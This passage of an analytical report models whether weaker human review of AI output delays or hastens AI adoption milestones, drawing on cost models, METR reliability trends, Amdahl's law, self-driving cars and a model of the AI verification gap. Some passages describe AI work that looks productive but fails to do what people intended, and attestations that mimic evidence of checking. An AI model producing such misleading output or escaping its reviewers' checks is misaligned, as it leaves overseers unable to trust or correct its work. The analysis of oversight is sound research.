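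Measuring p directly takes a lot of expert time. Even after checking 800 answers, experts would know an error rate near 10% only to within about two percentage points, and the bars for rubber-stamping and for no review differ by less than that.

The loss from an uncaught error is perhaps the hardest of these numbers to learn, because a few errors may account for most of it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that when experts rated the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to a human's work, they called roughly 3% catastrophic. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but worse than the human's. If 97% of uncaught errors cost 100 and the other 3% cost 30,100, the average is 1,000. After 20 uncaught errors, the company would still have a slightly better than even chance of having seen none of the expensive ones. It might then estimate L at 100, which would make almost any AI look worth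 using.

### From reliability to months

To turn a change in the bar into a delay, one needs to know how fast AI errors become rarer. If they halve every T months, moving from one break-even reliability to another takes:

months = T × log₂(old tolerable error rate / new tolerable error rate)

Suppose T is six months. When a company that bears the whole loss goes from careful review to rubber-stamping, its tolerable error rate falls from 20% to 11.3%. That is 0.82 of a halving, so the company starts using AI about five months later. For a company that bears a fifth of the loss, the tolerable error rate rises from 34.5% to 51.7%, and it starts using AI about three and a half months sooner. The company that wrongly believes d is still 0.9 starts nearly eight months sooner than it would have with careful review. If review is useless and the company knows it, the delay is just over six months.

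The evidence on T is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, tracks the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that an AI completes with 50% success. This horizon doubled every 207 days. The horizon for 80% success doubled just as fast but was four to six times shorter, and there was too little data to measure one for 95%.

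Longer horizons don't translate directly into fewer errors on a task of fixed length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. If so, the error rate on a short task roughly halves whenever the horizon doubles, so T is about seven months and the five-month delay becomes about six. Ord abandoned that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, because another analyst had shown that success declines differently with task length. On the new curve, doubling the horizon cuts errors on short tasks by only about a third. T is then about eleven months at METR's 2025 pace, or just under seven if horizons double every four months. Ord considers estimates for 99% success deeply uncertain on any curve.

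Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the new curve can't show that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work on a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant chance of failure per minute, would produce the same curve. But the conversion to months needs only the curve, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

AI errors in ordinary office work seem to be disappearing much more slowly. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on text-based tasks from people experienced in the work. Output passed if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the failure rate fell at a pace that would halve it every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, the five-month delay becomes roughly two years, and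 the three and a half months gained become about a year and a half.

In the same data, the length of task that AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The two figures are compatible because success depended little on length, since a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. A small improvement at every length therefore greatly increases the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, even though most of the errors remain.

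For work like drafting contracts, the slower estimate seems more relevant because it comes from office tasks and human judgement. But its ratings stop in late 2025, and an output that needs edits doesn't necessarily contain an error that would cost anyone 1,000. Six months is therefore best read as a fast case for office work, and the direction of each shift is more reliable than its length.

AI models may also make fewer errors on average without improving much in other ways that matter to reviewers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks for whether they behaved consistently, coped with small changes and could predict when they were likely to fail. These scores improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy rose. So a company that cuts review by reading only the drafts its AI is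 unsure about can't assume that this will work better with each new model.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The model has so far ignored human error, which makes AI look worse than it is. Suppose lawyers get one clause in twenty wrong, whether they write from scratch or repair an AI draft, and nobody catches these errors. For a company that bears the whole loss, the bar falls from 0.80 to 0.63 with careful review and from 0.89 to 0.83 with rubber-stamping. The delay from rubber-stamping therefore grows from five months to nearly seven. If the company bears a fifth of the loss, rubber-stamping still brings use forward, by about three months.

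Where people are often wrong, even a poor AI can be worth using unread. Write q for the probability that the person gets the task right. With no review, the bar is:

p* = q − (h − a) / L

In Huang and colleagues' example, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in only 44.7% of cases, and the AI in 36.8%. With the costs in the illustration, the bar would be about 35%, so the AI would clear it even if nobody checked its work. But missing a tumour may cost far more than ten times as much as reading an X-ray, and then the AI wouldn't clear the bar.

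The model also assumes that every uncaught error costs the same, however many there are. A company could probably absorb the loss from one bad clause, but a hundred might make it lose its insurance. If the loss per error doubles to 2,000 once the company uses AI at scale, the bar becomes 0.87 with careful review and 0.94 with rubber-stamping. A company that began rubber-stamping at 0.89, when its volume was small, would then pay about 191 per clause. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Once its likely losses exceed that, further errors cost it nothing, so higher volume can also reduce the share of the losses it bears.

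Growing volume also reduces coverage if the number of reviewers is fixed. In Gan's example, doubling the number of drafts cuts the share that get a check from 60% to 40%. If lawyers do every check to the careful standard, this raises the bar only from 0.88 to 0.89. Most of the increase happens earlier, when coverage falls from 100% to 60% and the bar rises from 0.80 to 0.88.

Errors also tend to cluster. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if each run were independent. This doesn't change the expected cost in the basic model, where every error costs the same. It matters more when losses grow with volume, because a flaw that the AI puts into every liability clause could reach hundreds of contracts at once. A reviewer who finds such a flaw can correct it everywhere, but will miss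 it in every contract if they don't know to look for it.

Clustered errors also make retries less useful. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 cuts the cost of their tasks by a factor of 1.18 with one attempt and 1.63 with unlimited attempts. They get the larger figure by assuming that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the AI fails the same tasks every time, the company pays to review each new draft without getting a usable one.

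The most important assumption may be that d stays the same as the AI improves. Naito argues that checking can become more expensive as errors get rarer. Under Yin and colleagues' illustrative effort curves, a fixed bonus for each correct clause would make the detection rate proportional to the AI's error rate. The table applies this proportional detection rate to a company that bears the whole loss, with d = 0.90 at p = 0.80 and review still costing 60.

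| p | Cost per clause if d stays at 0.90 | d if it falls with the error rate | Cost per clause if d falls | Cost per clause with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 | 202 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0.45 | 122 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 72 | 0.23 | 102 | 52 |
| 0.98 | 66 | 0.09 | 80 | 22 |

When detection falls this way, the company breaks even when p is 0.80, then starts losing money as the AI improves. It can stop the losses by dropping review once p reaches 0.90. But if its customers insist on a full-length review, it doesn't break even again until p is about 0.95. If errors halve every six months, that is roughly a year after it first broke even.

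## The case that worse review delays the milestones

In the cost model, a company that goes from careful review to rubber-stamping starts using AI about five months later. For worse review to hold back transformative AI by years, five premises have to be true:

1. AI can't transform the economy unless people use it for work in which errors are costly.
2. Buyers, insurers or regulators won't accept that work below a set quality.
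3. Human review can't close the gap between that quality and what AI produces.
4. Nothing else can close it either.
5. AI becomes reliable well after it becomes capable.

If all five premises hold, costly work has to wait for reliable AI, and the wait gets longer as reviewers get worse. Several well-known sceptics of fast AI progress defend some of these premises, usually for reasons largely unrelated to worsening review.

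### Forgiving work and costly work

In their sceptical essay in The Gradient, Ramani and Wang argue that growth can't accelerate much while housing, energy, transport and healthcare stay as they are. These sectors make up over a third of US GDP, and mistakes in any of them can kill people.

The obvious reply is that mistakes do less harm in a lot of valuable work. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, guessed in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that work people could do from home is 10% to 20% of the economy, or a few trillion dollars a year in the US alone. He said failure isn't especially harmful in many jobs, but made an exception for production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers.

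Suppose AI did a fifth of all work for free, and people still wanted everything else in the same proportions. The economy would grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, equal to about eleven years of growth at 2% a year. That would be remarkable, but much smaller than the industrial revolution. AI could therefore pass many use milestones by doing only work where mistakes do little harm, but reaching a measured-output milestone on the scale of the industrial revolution would also require work where mistakes do serious harm. The main way around this is for AI to speed up AI research first, then take on the higher-stakes work once it has improved.

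### Who enforces a minimum quality

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that safety already puts strong "speed limits" on AI in high-stakes work. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since testers can't anticipate everything a complex model will encounter. Regulators often enforce the limits. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI, though these have since been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

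One of their own examples counts against a firm minimum. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs turned out to be whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Neither buyers nor regulators prevented hospitals from using the tool before it worked.

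The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey comes closer than most writers to making the whole delay argument. Writing in the Taipei Times in May 2026, he describes a "verification tax", the time people spend checking that an AI's draft is right. He expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulation, professional norms, insurance and courts catch up. A federal judge in Texas, for example, makes lawyers certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language through traditional legal research.

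However, a reviewer can sign a certificate without checking the work carefully. Frey also recounts how Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion full of invented citations and other AI errors. The opposing lawyers caught the errors after the firm's own reviewers had missed them. Most work has no opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. And if insurance still has to catch up, insurers presumably aren't enforcing much of a minimum standard yet.

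The length of the delay depends heavily on whether somebody holds the finished work to a fixed standard. Suppose the company's customers insist that 98% of its clauses are right. The company meets that standard when the model gets 80% of clauses right (p = 0.80) and the lawyer corrects 90% of the bad ones (d = 0.90). If the lawyer starts rubber-stamping and d falls to 0.20, the company needs a model with p = 0.975. The model's error rate then has to fall from 20% to 2.5%, which takes 18 months if errors halve every six months. Without the customers' standard, the same change delayed the company by only five months, because cheaper review partly made up for the extra bad clauses. But if the customers never test the clauses and merely ask for a lawyer's signature, their standard causes no delay.

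### Amdahl's law and the weakest step

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up of a process when one part of it can't go any faster:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Here s is the share of the original time that can't shrink, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose a law firm spends 100 hours on a batch of contracts, 20 of them on review. If AI makes the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the batch takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so the firm works 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, the batch would still take 20 hours, so the firm could work at most five times as fast.

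The limit changes if review itself changes:

| What happens to review | Hours of review per batch | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| It takes as long as before | 20 | 5 |
| Lawyers need twice as long to catch the same errors | 40 | 2.5 |
| Lawyers rubber-stamp in a quarter of the time | 5 | 20 |

Amdahl's law therefore supports the delay reading only if someone holds reviewers to their old standard. If they start skimming, the maximum speed rises, as the hastening reading predicts.

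By the same arithmetic, the claim that human review can't close the quality gap is only sometimes true. A firm that no longer needs people to write drafts can move them to checking, so it could produce five times as many contracts with every clause read as carefully as before. Human review falls behind only when AI output grows more than fivefold, or when the people who used to draft can't check well. Frey worries about the second problem in the long run, since firms that hire fewer junior lawyers train fewer people who can spot an AI's mistakes.

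The time needed to check AI work also varies a lot. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14% on standardised tasks whose results were fairly easy to judge. In another trial, AI tools made experienced programmers about 19% slower on their own projects, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Those tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared since.

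Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. If construction is half the work in The Gradient's toy economy, making writing a hundred times faster only about doubles output under Amdahl's formula, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. Ramani and Wang trace the idea to William Baumol in the 1960s. They also quote the growth economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, who say growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" and extend this to the production of ideas. Matt Clancy, whom they also quote, concludes that growth doesn't accelerate at all if some steps of invention resist automation.

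There is historical evidence for this effect. Ramani and Wang cite a finding by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed US productivity growth. But review limits growth in these models only while it remains essential, and a firm can stop reviewing contracts more easily than people can stop buying expensive healthcare.

Steve Newman's 2025 post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the law to AI research. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumed that AI would speed up AI research fivefold at the first of its superhuman milestones and 2,000-fold by the last. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, the tasks that AI can't speed up must make up no more than 0.05% of the original work. Newman thought the law often starts to matter at speed-ups as small as twofold. In a comment thread, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite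 direction*, he imagined that AI gave little help with 10 of the 200 or so activities in AI research. If these made up 1% of the work, research could speed up at most 100-fold.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman then withdrew part of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt had pointed out that each milestone in *AI 2027* refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" must beat people at every task that would otherwise hold up research, so Amdahl's law does little to slow research once one exists. Newman replied that such an AI might take longer to build. If so, the bottleneck delays the milestone instead of the progress after it. An AI that still needs people to check its results hasn't reached the milestone.

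Evidence from Anthropic suggests that at least a twofold speed-up is possible. METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, studied the company from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

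The estimate comes from tasks that are easy to check, where review should hold progress back least. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Other ways to contain errors

A company without enough good reviewers can still test the work automatically or have a second AI check it. It can also limit the damage from errors that get through. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a good example of regulation. It is also an example of society making errors tolerable without making them rarer. In the contract example, halving the loss from an uncaught error would lower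 the bar with rubber-stamping from 0.89 to 0.78, slightly below the original bar with careful review.

These substitutes work worst when quality is a matter of judgement. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts sorting legal requests by area of law, which has clear right answers, with preparing a legal filing, which has none. A company can't write an automatic test for the second kind of task, and much of what its experienced staff know isn't written down.

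*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America relayed the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like checking a contract, but both results suggest that AI is worse at judging other people's work than at coding.

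The claim that nothing can replace human review is weak for code with good tests and stronger for legal strategy or choosing a research direction. It also applies only to current AI, so the delay ends if AI becomes good enough at judging work.

### How long reliability takes

Karpathy describes reliability as a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and he says each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months.

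A reviewer who catches 90% of errors adds one nine of reliability, because she cuts the errors that get through by a factor of ten. If she stops catching errors and the required quality stays the same, the company has to wait for the AI to gain that nine itself, which would take about two years at Tesla's pace.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides a second estimate. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Horizons for 80% success have been four to six times shorter than those for 50%, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours 40 minutes to 4 hours. AI therefore went from completing tasks of a little over two hours 50% of the time to completing them 80% of the time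 in about nine months or less.

METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because it would need many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But it expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. METR's curve also implies how far behind they should be. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. If the 80% horizon is R times shorter than the 50% horizon, the lag for any success rate x is:

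lag in doublings = log₂(R) × ln(x / (1 − x)) / ln 4

The table uses R from 4 to 6. It gives the time between reaching 50% success on tasks of a given length and reaching higher success rates on tasks of that length, for two speeds of progress.

| Success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if they double every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 6 | 8 to 10 months | 14 to 18 months |
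| 90% | 9 to 17 | 13 to 16 months | 22 to 28 months |
| 99% | 99 to 380 | 27 to 34 months | 45 to 58 months |

Most of this lag would exist even if reviewers were perfect. Worse review adds the time the AI needs to learn to avoid the errors that reviewers used to catch. In the contract example, losing the lawyer raises the reliability the AI needs from 80% to 98%. By the same formula, that improvement takes 14 to 19 months if horizons double every four months and about 25 to 32 months at the slower pace. The slower figure is close to Karpathy's, though that could easily be a coincidence.

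The figures for 99% are the least certain, since they extend the curve far beyond METR's data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a straight line, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 3 to 10 minutes. Because difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in the model could lengthen its 99% horizon several times over.

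METR's tasks are also getting too easy. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR acknowledged that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

The original tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, and models do worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of task, including self-driving, and METR now expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years even if horizons double every four months.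 This lag adds to those in the table.

OpenAI's figures come from its own research, which is closer to ordinary work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success kept rising at the same pace, going from 50% to 80% would take about eight or nine months, similar to the lag in METR's data.

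However, Naam points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Success rates also differ by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

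One could object that ability and reliability aren't really separate, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often less consistent when they repeated the same task, though they were generally better at coping with small changes and at judging their own chances of success.

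An average success rate can also make a model look less useful than it is. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A company that knows which tasks are in the first group can give them to the model without waiting for the average to improve, but it would need careful reviewers to identify those tasks.

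All of this points to a delay of months or a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic transformation to take decades, but partly for other reasons, such as the time organisations need to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them. Worse review can explain only a small part of a delay that long.

### Self-driving cars

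Self-driving cars are a useful test because their developers planned for a person to watch the AI and catch its mistakes. A self-driving truck from Carnegie Mellon University was on the road in 1986. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, in about 2014. By October 2025, thousands of cars were driving themselves, a number he still called minimal. The Gradient cites a review of 31 predictions that industry insiders had made about self-driving since 1960. All 27 that had come due were wrong.

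In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention for the crash, and also criticised Uber for doing too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash.

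This case fits the delay reading. The driver's detection rate had fallen sharply, and a death forced people to notice. Investigators could trace the death to one car, one driver and one company, which would rarely be possible for harm caused by a bad contract clause.

Waymo also began with a person in the front seat. To remove that person, it needed software reliable enough to drive safely without someone ready to grab the wheel. Reliability may not have fully replaced human review, though. Karpathy believes remote operators help these cars more than passengers might expect, but he admits he doesn't know how Waymo's system works.

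It is unclear how much of the long wait for self-driving cars was due to reliability. Patel suggested that developers spent much of it teaching cars to recognise their surroundings, which newer AI models can do from the start. Karpathy wasn't convinced that newer models start with this ability, but he agreed that software spreads much faster than anything physical, and he thought Waymo had few cars because they were still too expensive to run. Driving also requires unusually high reliability. By Patel's figures, a person makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years. Most office work tolerates far more errors, so the delay there will probably be shorter than it was for cars.

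Tesla and other carmakers began selling partly self-driving cars, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road, years before the software was good enough to drive alone. They could do this because the driver stays responsible. Weak human supervision didn't cause the same delay for these cars, since drivers only had to accept responsibility for watching the road, however well they watched it.

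## The case that worse review brings the milestones sooner

The argument that worse review brings the milestones sooner applies the logic of partly self-driving cars to work in general. Its premises are that AI work is far cheaper than human work, that the losses from errors come late or fall on other people, and that a nominal sign-off satisfies the rule or the customer. Competitors therefore deploy AI with nominal sign-offs, and the output is counted when it is bought, even if someone later finds a fault. If all of this is true of enough work, worse review brings forward the milestones defined by AI use or measured output.

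### AI work is cheap and its errors cost the user little

Before counting errors, rubber-stamping raises the cost model's saving per clause from 38 to 93, so more than half of the possible saving comes from not reading the drafts.

However, worse review can't speed up adoption much where the main obstacle is integrating AI into the workplace. Catalini and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models. Most of that exposure depends on extra software or on changes to how the organisation works, and skimming AI output doesn't reduce the expense of either.

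Managers have less reason to avoid errors that are likely to surface after they leave. Suppose bad clauses surface after five years, and the manager who decides to use AI has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year. The manager then has only about a one-in-three chance of still being there when the errors surface. If the manager ignores any losses after leaving, a loss of 1,000 counts as about 330. Rubber-stamping then lowers the break-even reliability slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, although the company bears the whole loss. Ordinary discounting wouldn't have this effect. At 10% a year, the loss would still count as about 620, and rubber-stamping would raise the break-even reliability from 0.75 to 0.82.

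Insurers, courts and regulators can make companies care about losses that come later or fall on other people. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep paying for expert checkers in healthcare, financial services and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm. They expect checking to collapse where the harm is spread thinly and enforcement is weak. On this view, worse review hastens the use of AI mainly in work whose failures nobody can trace, which may be a large part of the economy but isn't all of it.

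### A signature is enough, and rivals deploy

A signature can replace careful review only if the customer can't tell whether the work was carefully reviewed. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) compares this to the problem of hidden quality that the economist George Akerlof described in the used-car market. If AI can produce attestations that look like evidence of checking, checked and unchecked work sell at the same price.

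Suppose two companies use a model with p = 0.90. Each bears a fifth of the loss from an uncaught error, and its customers bear the rest.

| Kind of review | Company's cost per clause | Customers' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 73 | 8 | 81 |
| Rubber stamp | 25 | 64 | 89 |

If each company charges what it spends on a clause, well-informed customers choose careful review, because 81 is less than 89. Customers who see only a signature from each company buy the clause that costs 25. The careful company then has to rubber-stamp too or lose its business, although everyone together would be better off if it kept reviewing carefully.

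The careful company could avoid this by offering to pay for any loss its clauses cause. It can sell that guarantee for 81, while the rubber-stamping company would have to charge 89. In Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini similarly predicts that profits will go to companies that understand the risks of AI work and can underwrite them. A guarantee helps only if the company can still pay when the errors surface, so it should work better for a large insurer than for a start-up with a year's cash.

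The evidence for competitive pressure is weaker than the argument for it. Murray writes that AI-generated code often ships even when nobody can realistically audit it all, but gives no figures. Pressure can also come from inside a company. In an extension of their model, Huang and colleagues find that constraints on workers can make manual work or intensive checking infeasible, so they delegate more or check less. Overloaded reviewers may therefore increase a company's use of AI even without competitive pressure.

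### Output counts from the day of sale

A company records the revenue from a clause when it sells the clause. If the parts fail in 2031, nobody subtracts the clause from the output of 2026. The company that supplies the AI also collects its fee immediately and can spend the money on a better model. Unchecked work may therefore bring even capability milestones forward a little, because the fees can fund research before anyone discovers the errors in the work.

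But cheap work brings in little revenue. If the price of a clause falls from 100 to 25, the company has to sell four times as many clauses to earn the same revenue. Statisticians adjust for falling prices when they measure real output, so they would record four times the output if they treated a rubber-stamped clause as the same product as a carefully reviewed one. Revenue can therefore stay flat during a boom in AI work, while real output statistics overstate the boom.

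The errors eventually show up in the statistics. When the parts fail and a factory stands idle, its lost production lowers GDP in 2031. A measured-output milestone based on a single year's growth could still come early, but one that requires a decade of fast growth would be met only if growth stayed fast despite the failures.

### How the model works

Catalini and colleagues give the most detailed version of the hastening argument. They arrange all the tasks in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. In the simplified version of their model, each task i has two costs:

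cost to automate: c_A(i) = i / K_C

cost to verify: c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

K_C is the computing power and knowledge available to AI, so automation gets cheaper as either grows. In the cost to verify, w is the wage, S_nm is the experience of the people who check the work, and t_fb is the time until the true outcome is known. That time is milliseconds for a compilation error and years for a venture-capital investment. The formula counts the wait as a cost because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until then. If it takes ten years instead of five to learn whether a clause was sound, verifying it costs twice as much, even though the lawyer reads it in the same twenty minutes.

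AI is worth using for a task when c_A is below the wage, and people can afford to verify the task when c_H is below a budget B. The share of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough is m_A, and the share that people can afford to verify is m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, covers tasks that meet both conditions. An economy of 100 tasks might look like this:

| | People can afford to verify | Verification costs too much |
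|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than people | 40 ("Safe Industrial Zone") | 20 ("Runaway Risk Zone") |
| People are cheaper than AI | 10 ("Human Artisan Zone") | 30 ("Pure Tacit Zone") |

Here m_A is 0.60, m_H is 0.50 and s_v is 0.40. Catalini and colleagues call m_A − m_H the measurability gap, which is 0.10 in this example. The gap understates the problem because the 10 tasks that people can verify but AI can't do cheaply offset half of the 20 that AI does without affordable checks. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the runaway risk zone as m_A − s_v, or 0.20 here.

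More computing power eventually makes AI the cheaper option for all 100 tasks. If people can still afford to verify only 50 of them, the runaway risk zone grows from 20 tasks to 50. The authors also claim that automation erodes the expertise that verification needs, which would make the zone even larger.

Firms don't stay out of this zone. Catalini and colleagues write that the verification bottleneck "does not stop deployment", because a firm saves the wage at once and pays for a failure only if someone holds it liable. For a given amount of AI labour, L_a, the firm chooses the verification budget B that minimises:

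C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v(B)) × L_a

C(B) is what the firm spends on verification. τ is alignment, the degree to which the AI does what people intended, from 0 to 1. ℓ is the price the firm pays for each unit of harm. When ℓ is zero, only C(B) remains, so the firm verifies as little as it can.

The harm itself is the rest of the last term, without the price:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

X_A, the "Trojan Horse" externality, is the amount of AI labour that consumes resources and looks productive but fails to do what people wanted. In this formula, s_v is the verified share of the work that firms have actually given to AI. In the example, AI does 60 tasks and people verify 40, so a third of its work goes unverified. If AI does 900 hours of work, spread evenly over the tasks, and τ is 0.9, then X_A is 0.1 × 1/3 × 900 = 30 hours. If reviewers get worse and can verify only 20 of the 60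 tasks, X_A doubles to 60 hours.

In this model, worse review doesn't speed up deployment. The condition for using AI compares c_A with the wage and doesn't include verification, so AI takes over the same tasks on the same dates however good the reviewers are. Deployment comes sooner only than it would in a world where firms hold back whatever they can't verify. The cost model earlier in this report does allow for a speed-up, because there the company pays for review and saves money when the lawyer skims.

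### Where the same model implies delay

The delay reading rests on equation 5 in the paper, which gives the economy's capacity for measurable work:

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

Capacity is T_m, the time people spend on that work themselves, plus verified AI labour. With 100 hours of human work and 900 hours of AI work, two-thirds of which is verified, capacity is 700 hours. If the verified share drops to one-third, capacity falls to 400 hours. Someone who counts all human and AI hours would get 1,000 in both cases.

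Under the equation, deployment can therefore grow faster than real value. Catalini emphasised this gap in an interview, Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*. He called verification "the final bottleneck" for many tasks that AI can already do, and said this bottleneck "shapes the timeline". Someone who read only the interview could easily think he supports the delay reading.

Catalini and colleagues go further, claiming that realised value is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". Equation 5 doesn't imply a cap. If the verified share stays at two-thirds, doubling AI labour from 900 to 1,800 hours also doubles the verified part, from 600 to 1,200. Real value stops growing only if the verified share falls as fast as the volume rises. They do say that verification can't keep up with volume, but in their core equations the verified share, s_v, depends on the types of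 task, not the number of hours.

Under Gan's capacity formula, limited review slows the growth of reliable output but caps it only if machines can do none of the checking. In his example, where machines handle a fifth of the checking, doubling the drafts from 100 to 200 raises the number of checked drafts from 60 to 80 and triples the number of unchecked drafts from 40 to 120.

Even the rise in nominal output is missing from the equations. The paper defines output, Y, to include only verified AI labour. Yet the authors later write that measured GDP, which they also call Y, "explodes" as unverified agents carry out enormous numbers of transactions. Both claims can be true if recorded output is a separate quantity, like the observer's 1,000 hours, but the paper has no equation for it. The paper therefore derives the lag in real value from its model but only asserts the boom in measured output.

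One of the paper's side arguments even suggests that capability milestones would come later. When experts correct an AI's work, their corrections become training data that makes further automation cheaper. A lawyer who stops correcting clauses stops producing that data, so m_A should grow more slowly. If the company trains its model on her approvals anyway, the model learns from bad clauses as if they were good ones. Catalini and colleagues leave this effect out of their core model to keep the mathematics manageable.

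### How far to trust the model

The authors don't calibrate the model with data. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they leave the full formal treatment of several extensions for a later version. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) still described the study as a working paper in June. The authors' statement that AI will transform the global economy over the next 12 to 24 months doesn't come from the equations, which contain no dates.

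The paper has drawn little published criticism. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, enjoyed its ideas but asked whether it was "theory slop". He thought parts of it read like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which seemed to him to be there more for show than for support. A couple of people he talked to agreed, though he admitted there was no way to know. The authors do thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for "scalable execution", and say they did the verification themselves.

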